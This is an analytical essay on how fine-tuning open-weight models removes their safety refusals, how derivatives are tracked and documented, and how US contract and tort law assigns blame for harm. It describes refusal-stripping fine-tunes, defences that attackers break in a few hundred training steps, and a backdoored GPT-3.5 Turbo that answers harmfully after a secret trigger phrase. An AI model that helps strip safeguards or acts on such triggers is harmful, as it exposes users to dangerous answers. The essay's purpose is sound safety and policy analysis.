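One fine-tuner moves y from 0 to 3, and the refusal rate stays at 100%. Another moves x from 0 to 1, a third as far, and the rate drops to 50%. The slope of S at the starting point is zero in both directions, so a check of the first tiny step would have cleared both fine-tuners.

A real model has billions of weights, and nobody has a reliable list of the ones that correspond to x. *SafeTune* took a first step by identifying roughly 450 candidate neurons in the clinical assistant. For now, a conditional disclaimer should require new tests after any fine-tuning, however slight.

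### What the developer can do before release

A developer could try to make refusals harder to remove, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the methods so far have had limited success. Their inventors often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps. More resistant defences also tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

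Those tests simulate an attacker, but the heater manufacturer isn't one. A defence that a determined attacker can break might still protect a model from careless training on transcripts of obliging replies. Researchers would have to test that separately, because a defence that works against one kind of training may not work against another.

Developers can also filter the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, so that the model never acquires certain dangerous knowledge. Results on this method conflict. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes work by O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats. The protection lasted through thousands of steps of later fine-tuning. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

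OpenAI had less success when it cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. The most likely explanation is that the remaining half still gave the model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject.

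Filtering has limits even when it works. O'Brien and colleagues' model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. An attacker may also be able to run thousands of training steps in minutes for tens of dollars, so filtering is durable only in a relative sense. It also seems to work for whole fields of science but not for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering wouldn't help the heater customer, because a model needs information about safety cut-offs to answer questions about heaters, so the developer can't remove it.

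Changes made during or after fine-tuning can restore some of the lost safety. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of safe refusals into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's harmfulness rate was 5.5% before fine-tuning and 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone. With 500 refusal examples added, the rate after fine-tuning was 19.7%, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%. *SafeTune* reports better results from SafeMerge, which adjusts the fine-tuned weights layer by layer. In under five seconds, it brought the clinical assistant's refusal rates back towards the original model's and left medical accuracy essentially unchanged.

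Only the fine-tuner can apply these repairs, because the original developer usually never sees the derivative. But the developer could publish the refusal examples, the test questions and a repair tool alongside the weights, much as MIPS Technologies supplied Cavium with test programs. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that original developers are unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification, while fine-tuners may know too little about the underlying model to find those risks themselves.

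### Tracing a harm to the fine-tune

Suppose that the heater manufacturer and the model's developer disagree about who is to blame for the customer's burn. They run the same 100 harmful requests on the original and the derivative, with the same system prompt and settings. These results are invented:

| | Derivative refuses | Derivative complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 68 | 24 | 92 |
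| Original complies | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Refusals fell from 92 to 70. The inner cells are more informative than the totals because they allow something like the "but for" test that chip vendors apply to infringement claims. For 24 of the requests, only the derivative gave an unsafe answer. For another six, both models did. If the customer's question was among those six, the developer can't easily blame the fine-tuning.

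Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. The two models behaved differently on 26 requests. If fine-tuning had no real effect, each of those differences would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 2 would be

2 × (1 + 26 + 325) / 2^26 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 95,000, assuming the requests are independent of one another.

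A single request is harder to judge, since a model may refuse it on one attempt and comply on the next. The two companies could therefore ask the question about the cut-off 50 times on each model. Say the original gives a dangerous answer five times and the derivative 30 times, which is 10% against 60%. The excess, as a share of the derivative's dangerous answers, is

(0.60 − 0.10) / 0.60 ≈ 0.83

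So about five in six of the derivative's dangerous answers are beyond the number the original's rate would have produced, but nobody can tell whether the particular answer that harmed the customer was one of these extra answers.

The comparison covers only the requests on the list, and it can miss behaviour that depends on a trigger. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of their test instructions, but to 63.3% when a secret phrase followed each one. A list of harmful requests also won't show whether a model has started giving bad answers to innocent questions. And if all 100 requests are in English, the results may be a poor guide to how the model answers customers who write in Polish.

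Safety tests also need a judge, usually another AI model, to decide what counts as a refusal. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions incoherently and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. Their conclusions about fine-tuning could change with the choice of test or judge. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, the clinical assistant in *SafeTune* repeated a stock sentence about regulations, neither helping nor refusing. A judge that has to choose could reasonably count this answer as either.

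The developer of the original may bear some responsibility even for the 24 requests that changed. Perhaps its refusals were unusually fragile, and another model would have kept refusing after training on the same transcripts. The manufacturer could check by fine-tuning a rival model on them. If the rival kept nearly all its refusals, the transcripts alone wouldn't explain the loss. Qi and colleagues found some evidence that originals differ in this way. The same Alpaca data raised the harmfulness rate by 26 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16 in Llama, though the training methods also differed and may account for some of the gap.

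All of this depends on knowing which original model to test. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and notes that companies often have to decide whether to use such a model with incomplete information about how its supplier made it. The paper does not attribute all the loss of safety to any single training recipe. If three companies have fine-tuned a model in turn, testers could run the same 100 requests on each version to find the stage at which refusals fell, but only if somebody kept a copy from each stage.

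Methods for recovering a model's history are still immature. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, fine-tuning, quantization or merging with another model can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can test whether two particular models are related with little computation, but mapping the relationships among all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. They also have no good way to measure how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a large model is possible in principle, but currently takes far too much computing power. The heater manufacturer can avoid most of these problems by recording which model it downloaded and keeping the transcripts, the training settings and a copy of the original weights.

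## Who fine-tunes open-weight models and what they test

Few people who publish a fine-tuned model leave records as complete as that. Most derivatives on Hugging Face are published without a list of their training data, and in the closest counts available, only 5% to 10% have a model card with any information about safety. These counts cover only published models, so they would not include the heater manufacturer's chatbot.

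### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face (2026) reports that it grew to more than 2 million public models in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has 151,448 derivatives, according to the site's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were more than 300,000, presumably counting models hosted elsewhere as well.

Not all of these are fine-tunes. On 7 January 2026, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B had 845 fine-tunes, 617 adapters (small add-ons such as LoRA's extra tables), 25 merges and 230 quantized copies, according to *Safety Direction Adapter*. Many repositories have hardly any users, so Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts a derivative only if it has more than five downloads.

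Even so, no original developer could inspect them all. New Qwen derivatives appeared at a rate of 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba would need about 25 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, to spend an hour on each.

Williams and colleagues point out that fine-tuners range from individuals to large corporations. Individuals have become much more prominent. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models. Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% to 37% over the period, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17% to 39%. These figures include original models as well as derivatives, and a download doesn't prove that anyone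 used the model.

Some derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models across five generations, so a model in the fifth generation is four modifications away from the one IBM released. The original has 18 direct descendants, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own.

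The real chains may be longer. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reports that naming a parent model on Hugging Face is optional and that the site has no way to check the answer. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analyzed more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no model card or a card with no useful information about the model's origins. Even the informative cards often named only the first ancestor and omitted the generations in between.

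### Licences that lose their disclaimers

The open-weight licences exclude every warranty, but a user can only read that exclusion if the licence comes with the model, and it usually doesn't. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covers all the models on Hugging Face in August 2025 that the researchers could link both to a training dataset and to a working application on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of the 4,077 models in this group labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (a similar short licence), 95.8% did not include the full licence text.

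An ordinary user who sees only the label "MIT" never reads the words "as is", though a lawyer may know what the label means. Even when a model came with the proper documents, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its copyright notice. Engineers evidently know how to include a licence, though, since 74.2% of the applications had both a licence text and a copyright notice of their own.

Fine-tuners sometimes also change the licence. In Laufer and colleagues' data, parent and child models had different licences in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, and the child's licence was usually less restrictive. For example, derivatives of models under Google's Gemma licence are often labelled MIT or Apache, although the Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of Google's terms. The next user may never see Google's restrictions on use.

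*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traces licences from datasets through models to applications and finds that 37.5% of these chains drop at least one category of licence that applied earlier. It also cites an estimate that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets in the field meant for them.

### What the cards say about safety

Documentation shrinks as developers build new models from existing ones. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as that of the model it was built from, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

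Even the most popular models often have safety documentation that lacks detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on 11 January 2026, including originals. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had content specifically about safety, but this was often a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of who tested what. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports the same pattern in 100 Hugging Face cards, many of which mention safety evaluation but few of which describe it in any depth.

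*Safety Direction Adapter* contains the closest thing to a count of safety tests on derivatives. The researchers collected derivatives of six original models and used keywords to find model cards that discussed fine-tuning or safety. A language model then judged whether each card documented the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related aim or measure. The figures for the four small original models date from January 2026.

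| Original model | Derivatives found | Method documented | Dataset documented | Any safety note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 1–2 billion parameters | 2,688 | 1,060 (39%) | 362 (13%) | 147 (5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,085 (62%) | 815 (24%) | 324 (10%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 105 (80%) | 57 (43%) | 12 (9%) |

People who fine-tune larger models describe their methods and data more often, but no more than a tenth of the cards in any group mention safety. The last column probably overstates how many cards report a safety test. For example, one of the models the researchers chose for closer study has a "safety note" only because its creator wrote on the card that they had removed its refusals. The table is also better evidence of what fine-tuners document than of what they test, because some may run tests without writing them up.

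A safety note is also a poor guide to how a model behaves. The researchers ran several Llama-3.2-1B derivatives through five safety benchmarks. Vikhr, which had no safety note, scored 6.2 points better than Meta's own instruction-following version. Another derivative, whose card said it was trained on an NVIDIA content-safety dataset, scored 14.2 points worse than Meta's version. Its name suggests that it started from Meta's raw base model, which scored 17.5 points worse than the instruction-following version, so the safety training may well have helped. But someone reading the card could easily mistake it for a safer version of Meta's chat model.

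### What 19 creators do

Interviews give a better idea of what people do before they publish. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who fine-tune image models and share them online. Seventeen did it as a hobby alongside a full-time job, including a hair designer who makes a model of Afro hairstyles and a physiotherapist who makes one for educational materials. The other two built models for clients.

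Some creators test their models on lists of prompts, including things users are likely to type and words that should be off limits. One creator tries set prompts on several other people's models before choosing which to build on. Another started checking models before combining them because she had found some that produced harmful images. Many also show unfinished work to private groups on Discord, a chat service, although the feedback there is mostly about image quality, errors and whether anyone will want the model.

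The creators do all of this informally, relying on their own rules of thumb and on tips from friends. Seven of them resisted strict platform rules, partly because they couldn't say with confidence that their models were safe. They didn't know what was in the models they had started from, and they couldn't predict what users would do. "I can't control how every user plays it," one said. Original developers could say much the same about fine-tuners. If everyone in the chain disclaims the next person's conduct, nobody tests the final model.

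The creators' documentation reflects these worries. In it, they typically explain which uses they allow and how they want to be credited, but say little about how they trained the model.

Kang and colleagues also showed participants a guideline based on the rules of Civitai, a marketplace for image models. The guideline bars creators from releasing certain kinds of models, including some that depict minors or real people. It also recommends precautions, such as leaving images of minors out of the training data for any model that can generate sexual content. Twelve participants agreed that platforms must ban models capable of serious harm. Several participants found the guideline too vague to follow and wanted to know which training images were acceptable. Kang and colleagues suggest that platforms supply test prompts and checklists.

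Private groups may expel a member for copying someone else's model, but they don't strictly enforce bans on explicit content unless the content affects one of their own members.

Nineteen volunteers who make images can't represent everyone who fine-tunes models. A company that fine-tunes a language model for customer service may have lawyers and a testing team, or just one engineer working to a deadline.

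### Composer 2

Cursor, which VentureBeat describes as a $29.3 billion AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and promoted it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Within hours, a developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that records outgoing requests and found the model's ID in one of them.

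Both companies then confirmed the connection. Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March. Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, wrote "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!", according to TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Robinson added that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and Cursor's own training used the rest.

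Cursor later described Composer 2's training in a paper. The company built the next version, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi weights and did not disclose the additional training data (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).

Customers could not have learned from the launch announcement whose model they were using, and they found out so quickly only because Cursor had left an identifier in its traffic. Knowing a model's origin matters for security as well as for credit. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites research by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. These prompts work better on a model if they were developed against the model it was derived from than if they were developed against an unrelated one. Customers who don't know that Composer 2 comes from Kimi therefore can't tell which published attacks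 to try on it.

The case is much less informative about safety. In their statements, the companies discussed credit and computing power, and neither mentioned safety tests or harm to a user. Robinson's figure implies that Cursor used about three times as much computing power as the base model had needed. But, as in the fine-tuning experiments, the amount of training doesn't show how much of the original's safety behaviour survived, so Composer 2 could be safer or less safe than Kimi K2.5.

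### Harm from a derivative

Kang and colleagues describe two cases in which a derivative might have done harm, and the tracing is incomplete in both.

The first is GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber made by fine-tuning an open model on posts from an online forum and then uploaded to Hugging Face. It doesn't take a careful experiment to see that such a model would pick up its tone from those posts. Kang and colleagues say people could use it for harassment, but don't describe an incident in which anyone did.

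In the second case, one of the 19 creators said people had used his image model to make pornography, which he hadn't wanted. It is unclear whether his fine-tuning contributed, since the model he started from might have produced similar pictures.

Outsiders rarely have the prompts and both models needed to check, and the creators in the interviews learned of misuse mainly when someone reported it. A lack of reported harms would therefore be weak evidence that derivatives are safe.

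### Fine-tuners compared with chip licensees

A chip vendor knows much more about its licensee than the developer of an open-weight model knows about the people who fine-tune it. ARM knew that Marvell had its design, received fees for it and could audit its records. Someone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face may give only a username, has usually paid nothing, and may have deleted the training data. A duty to retest would be hard to enforce against that person, because the original developer might not learn that the derivative exists.

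Cursor's position is closer to Marvell's. Moonshot AI describes Cursor as a commercial partner, so the two companies could have agreed on tests and records, directly or through Fireworks AI. Whether they did is not public. Conditions like those MIPS Technologies set for Cavium seem most practical in such arrangements, which cover only a small share of fine-tuners but possibly a large share of all fine-tuners' customers.

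Those are also the derivatives that researchers can't see. Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own software, so the model doesn't appear in a count of Hugging Face repositories, and neither would a fine-tuned model that a bank or hospital runs on its own servers. These organisations may test more carefully than hobbyists because they have more to lose, or they may check only whether the model does its job. Finding out would require asking the companies which of the original developer's safety tests they ran again and seeing the results, since another survey of model cards wouldn't settle it.

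## What a disclaimer can do in American contract and tort law

When a derivative harms someone, how much the original developer's disclaimer protects it depends mostly on who is suing and what they lost. American courts generally let businesses agree by contract on which of them bears a financial loss. They are much less willing to enforce a disclaimer against someone who was physically injured, particularly if that person never saw the contract. Most of this law is state law, so the details vary.

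### Warranties and how sellers exclude them

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute, and nearly every state has enacted Article 2, which covers sales of goods. Under section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them, describing them or showing a sample, as long as this forms part of the basis of the bargain. The seller needn't use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, but mere praise or opinion doesn't count. Sections 2-314 and 2-315 add the implied warranties of merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose.

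Sellers can exclude the implied warranties fairly easily. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-316*, which follows the Code's usual wording, a written exclusion of merchantability must mention merchantability and be conspicuous, but "as is" normally excludes both implied warranties. According to the law firm Butler Snow, judges decide what is conspicuous from factors such as type size, contrasting colour and placement. Some states are stricter. FindLaw's *Vermont Statutes Title 9 A. Uniform Commercial Code, § 2-316* makes these exclusions unenforceable for new consumer goods.

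A buyer who inspects the goods before agreeing to the contract can also lose the implied warranty against defects that the inspection ought to have revealed. A company that tries out a hosted copy of a model before licensing the weights might lose protection this way, though not against a fault that ordinary tests would miss.

Express warranties are harder to disclaim. Courts must read the seller's statements and its disclaimer as consistent if they reasonably can, and if they can't, the disclaimer fails. Otherwise a seller could attract customers with a claim and withdraw it in the small print.

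In *Bell Sports v. Yarusso* (Delaware, 2000), a rider wearing a Bell helmet was paralysed in a crash on a motocross track. Bell wrote in the helmet's manual that a helmet's primary function is to reduce the harmful effects of a blow to the head. It also warned that no helmet can protect against every foreseeable impact, and it disclaimed other warranties. The jury found that Bell had not been negligent but had breached a warranty, and awarded about $1.8 million. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the verdict despite the disclaimer.

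A model card is a little like that manual. If a developer sold a model whose card said it refuses requests for dangerous instructions, an "as is" clause might not protect the developer when the released model complied with such requests. A past test score would be a weaker basis for a claim. Neither statement describes a derivative, so a fine-tuner would have to show that the original model didn't match its description when it was delivered.

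Section 2-719 lets a seller limit the buyer's remedies to repair or a refund, and exclude consequential losses unless that would be unconscionable. Courts presume that such an exclusion is unconscionable for injuries caused by consumer goods, but not for commercial losses. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (Washington, 2000), the construction company M.A. Mortenson used Timberline's bidding software, which had a bug, and submitted a bid for a hospital project that was about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug, but the court still enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's recovery to the fee it had paid.

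### Free downloads

Article 2 fits open-weight models badly. It defines a sale as passing title for a price, but someone who downloads Muse Glimmer gets a licence and pays nothing. Courts have still often applied Article 2 to paid software licences, including Mortenson's. Whether it covers free downloads is less certain.

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded a free program by clicking a button, and the only reference to the licence terms was further down the page. When some of them sued Netscape over the program's collection of browsing data, the company invoked the licence's arbitration clause. A federal appeals court ruled that they had never agreed to the clause because they had no reasonable notice of it. The court left open whether Article 2 covers downloaded software.

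By the same reasoning, a disclaimer might not bind someone who downloads a model that is labelled "MIT" but comes without the licence text, which Jewitt and colleagues found was usual on Hugging Face. But that would help the person very little, because the absence of a disclaimer doesn't create a warranty, and without a sale there may be no warranty to disclaim.

Judges have also hesitated to imply warranties in intellectual property deals. Contreras reprints *Loew's v. Wolff* (1951), in which Loew's, a film company, bought a story for $15,000 and then learned that another writer claimed a share. That writer's claim failed, but Loew's argued that the sellers had impliedly warranted a title free from reasonable doubt, as sellers of land do. The judge refused to imply that warranty. The case concerned ownership rather than quality, so it is only a loose precedent for disputes over how a model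 behaves.

Tort law, which covers wrongs outside contract, usually provides no remedy for purely financial losses that the contract doesn't cover. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that developers generally owe nothing in tort for economic harm from bad code. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, cites Scott (2008), in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*, for the conventional view that contractual limits on liability generally displace tort claims unless somebody suffers physical harm. Choi also notes that courts have been inconsistent, with some allowing tort claims for economic losses after data breaches.

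### Injured people outside the contract

The law is different when someone is physically injured. The basic claim is negligence, which requires the injured person to show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Until the early twentieth century, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that it had no contract with the victim. *MacPherson v. Buick* (New York, 1916) largely ended that defence. MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer and was driving it when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but the court held Buick responsible because a reasonable inspection would have found the defect. A fine-tuner that ships a model without testing it is in much the same position as Buick.

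Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The leading case is *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (California, 1963). William Greenman was using a power tool as a lathe when inadequate set screws let a piece of wood fly out and hit his forehead. Yuba argued that he had waited too long to give notice of a breach of warranty. The court held that Yuba's liability didn't depend on warranty law, so the notice deadline didn't matter. But courts often judge a product's design or warnings by asking what a reasonable manufacturer would have done, which brings strict liability close to negligence.

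In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (New Jersey, 1960), the court refused to enforce a disclaimer in such a case. Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed and the car hit a wall, injuring her. The small print on the back of the order form excluded every warranty except a promise to replace defective parts. The court let Helen Henningsen recover, although she had signed nothing.

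The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, later stated a similar rule in section 18 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under that section, a disclaimer does not bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim against a commercial seller of a new product for harm to a person. Restatements aren't binding until courts adopt them, but judges rely on them heavily. The rule only removes the disclaimer as a defence, so the victim must still establish a claim.

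### AI as a product

Strict liability and section 18 apply only to products, and courts disagree about whether software is one. The most important decision involving a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots in the company's app.

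The judge let the product liability claims continue, but only for defects in the app, not for ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages and programming the chatbots with human mannerisms. At this early stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

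The judge's distinction would weaken the heater customer's case, because the complaint is about words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also qualify. The heater customer would therefore do better to challenge the chatbot's design than its sentence about the cut-off. The customer could argue, for instance, that the manufacturer trained away a safeguard and never checked.

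Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reads *Garcia* as part of a trend that began with social media. Other decisions are mixed. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court decision that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, and a 2023 California trial court decision that refused to treat social media platforms as products but let negligence claims proceed.

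Many more cases are under way. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but that ruling concerned overlap with state court cases (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). OpenAI has asked another federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a language model is a product, and these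 cases all concern services that the developer runs itself.

Product liability covers only commercial distribution, so it may not cover weights released for free. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that publishes weights for business reasons, such as increasing demand for something else it sells, has arguably distributed a product commercially. A release with no such motive almost certainly falls outside product liability, though negligence would still apply unless a court made an exception on policy grounds. Ramakrishnan also warns against broadening the definition to include non-commercial releases, because it could then cover a hobbyist who downloads a defective model and builds it into a public app.

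### Suppliers of components

An original developer could argue that it supplied only a component. Under section 5 of the same Restatement, a component supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. Either the component was itself defective and that defect caused the harm, or the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

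*Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (New Jersey, 1996) shows how this protects suppliers. A company built a tank to a customer's specifications for use in a coffee plant. The plant's owner never installed the safety devices that the complete system needed, and scalding overflow from the tank burned a worker. The court held that the fabricator was not liable, because the tank became dangerous only as part of a system whose safety was someone else's responsibility.

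Garcia also sued Google as a component supplier. Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier language model. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reasoned that Google had supplied no component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and provided essential computing services. The court found these allegations together sufficient for the claim to continue.

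Open-weight developers shouldn't rely on the first part of that reasoning, because copying a file of weights is different from building something similar to a published technology. A fine-tuner starts with the developer's weights, and most of them may survive unchanged in the derivative, so fine-tuning looks much more like buying a part. The second part of the reasoning helps a developer that only uploads weights, because such a developer doesn't help build the fine-tuner's product. Moonshot AI's partnership with Cursor could be closer to substantial participation, depending on what Moonshot did.

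### Modified products

The traditional rule of strict liability covers a product that reaches the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (New York, 1980), a plastics company bought a moulding machine with a safety gate that kept workers' hands out, then cut a hole in the gate so that it could mould beads onto a cord. A 17-year-old employee's hand went through the hole and the machine crushed it. The jury put 40% of the blame on the machine's manufacturer and the rest on the employer, but New York's highest court reversed the verdict against the manufacturer. The court held that a manufacturer must design a safe product but needn't make the safety features impossible to remove, even if it could foresee that someone would remove them.

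People who strip the refusals from Amazon's Ergo resemble the company that cut the hole in Reed-Prentice's gate, and a court following *Robinson* would probably rule for Amazon. The comparison is less clear for the heater manufacturer, which trained its model on transcripts and did not know that it was removing a safety feature. Unlike Reed-Prentice, the developer had also invited people to modify its product by fine-tuning it.

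Other courts give more weight to whether the manufacturer could foresee the change. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (New Jersey, 1984), a die-casting machine sold without an interlock to protect the operator crushed a worker's hand after the employer changed how the machine started its cycle. The court let the claim go to a jury, which could find that the original design was still a cause of the injury if the alteration was foreseeable. For a model, the equivalent of the missing interlock would be refusals that were unusually fragile before anyone fine-tuned it.

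Even in New York, the modification defence doesn't always excuse a failure to warn. Luis Liriano, also 17, lost a hand in 1993 to a meat grinder made by Hobart. His employer's shop had removed the guard. Hobart had learned that many buyers removed the guards and had begun putting warnings on later machines, but the shop's grinder had none. New York's highest court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that a manufacturer may have to warn about a modification even when it isn't liable for the design. A federal jury put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the shop. A second jury then assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano.

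Failure to warn seems the most promising claim against an original developer. Published experiments show that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so developers can hardly call this unforeseeable. An "as is" clause puts the loss on the fine-tuner but doesn't describe what might go wrong. A sentence in the model card such as "fine-tuning on ordinary data can remove this model's refusals, so repeat these tests" would take almost no effort to add and would probably protect the developer better than a longer disclaimer.

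### Choi's argument against an open-source exception

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving a model away should not entitle its developer to more lenient treatment in court. According to Choi, people tend to assume that the label "open source" brings immunity, so sceptics focus on disputing whether a model deserves the label. Choi thinks the label shouldn't matter. An exception for open source would revive charitable immunity, a doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits and that courts have since discredited. In Choi's view, good intentions and public benefits do not excuse a failure to take due care.

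In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi develops the argument by comparing donated software with donated food and blood. The public needs all three, and each can injure people who had no way to check it. Legislatures have given food and blood donors some protection but have generally kept them liable for negligence or gross negligence. As an example of such protection, the Massachusetts warranty statute exempts blood and human tissue from the implied warranties of merchantability and fitness.

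Choi would hold code donors to a standard of professional negligence or gross negligence, which is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Hosting platforms such as GitHub would have parallel duties to make code easier to trace, and purely academic publication would be exempt. The argument extends "by principle" to open-weight models.

Choi's example of XZ Utils shows why it isn't enough to leave everything to the companies that use the code. XZ Utils, a compression tool included in almost every Linux system, was one person's unpaid hobby project. Between 2021 and 2024, pseudonymous users gradually took it over and inserted a backdoor. Another hobbyist noticed the backdoor just before the main distributors released the compromised version widely.

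Critics reply that liability would end open releases. Representative Zoe Lofgren said during the debate over a Californian AI bill that developers facing liability for misuse would naturally "stop releasing open-source models", Reason reported. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* adds that uncertain rules are harder on open developers, who have no custody of their models after release. These objections are serious against strict liability for whatever anyone does with a model, but weaker against Choi's proposal, under which a developer that took proper care before release would not be liable for being unable to recall the weights.

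Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, accepts that openness can increase misuse but would still exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems to encourage their growth. This exemption would require a definition of "fully open". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, prefer the term "open spectrum AI" because systems are open to different degrees. Most of the models discussed here might not qualify for Wu's exemption, because they were released by companies and without their training data. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, proposes a narrower safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

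Ramakrishnan favours negligence liability but worries that it discourages testing, because a developer that finds a danger creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Open release can also hide evidence, because victims will struggle to prove which model an attacker used, whereas a hosted service keeps logs. A developer that measured how fast fine-tuning removes its model's refusals could be worse off in court than one that never tested, unless judges treat the failure to test as negligent. Choi's standard would have to treat it as negligent to be much use.

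### Three claimants

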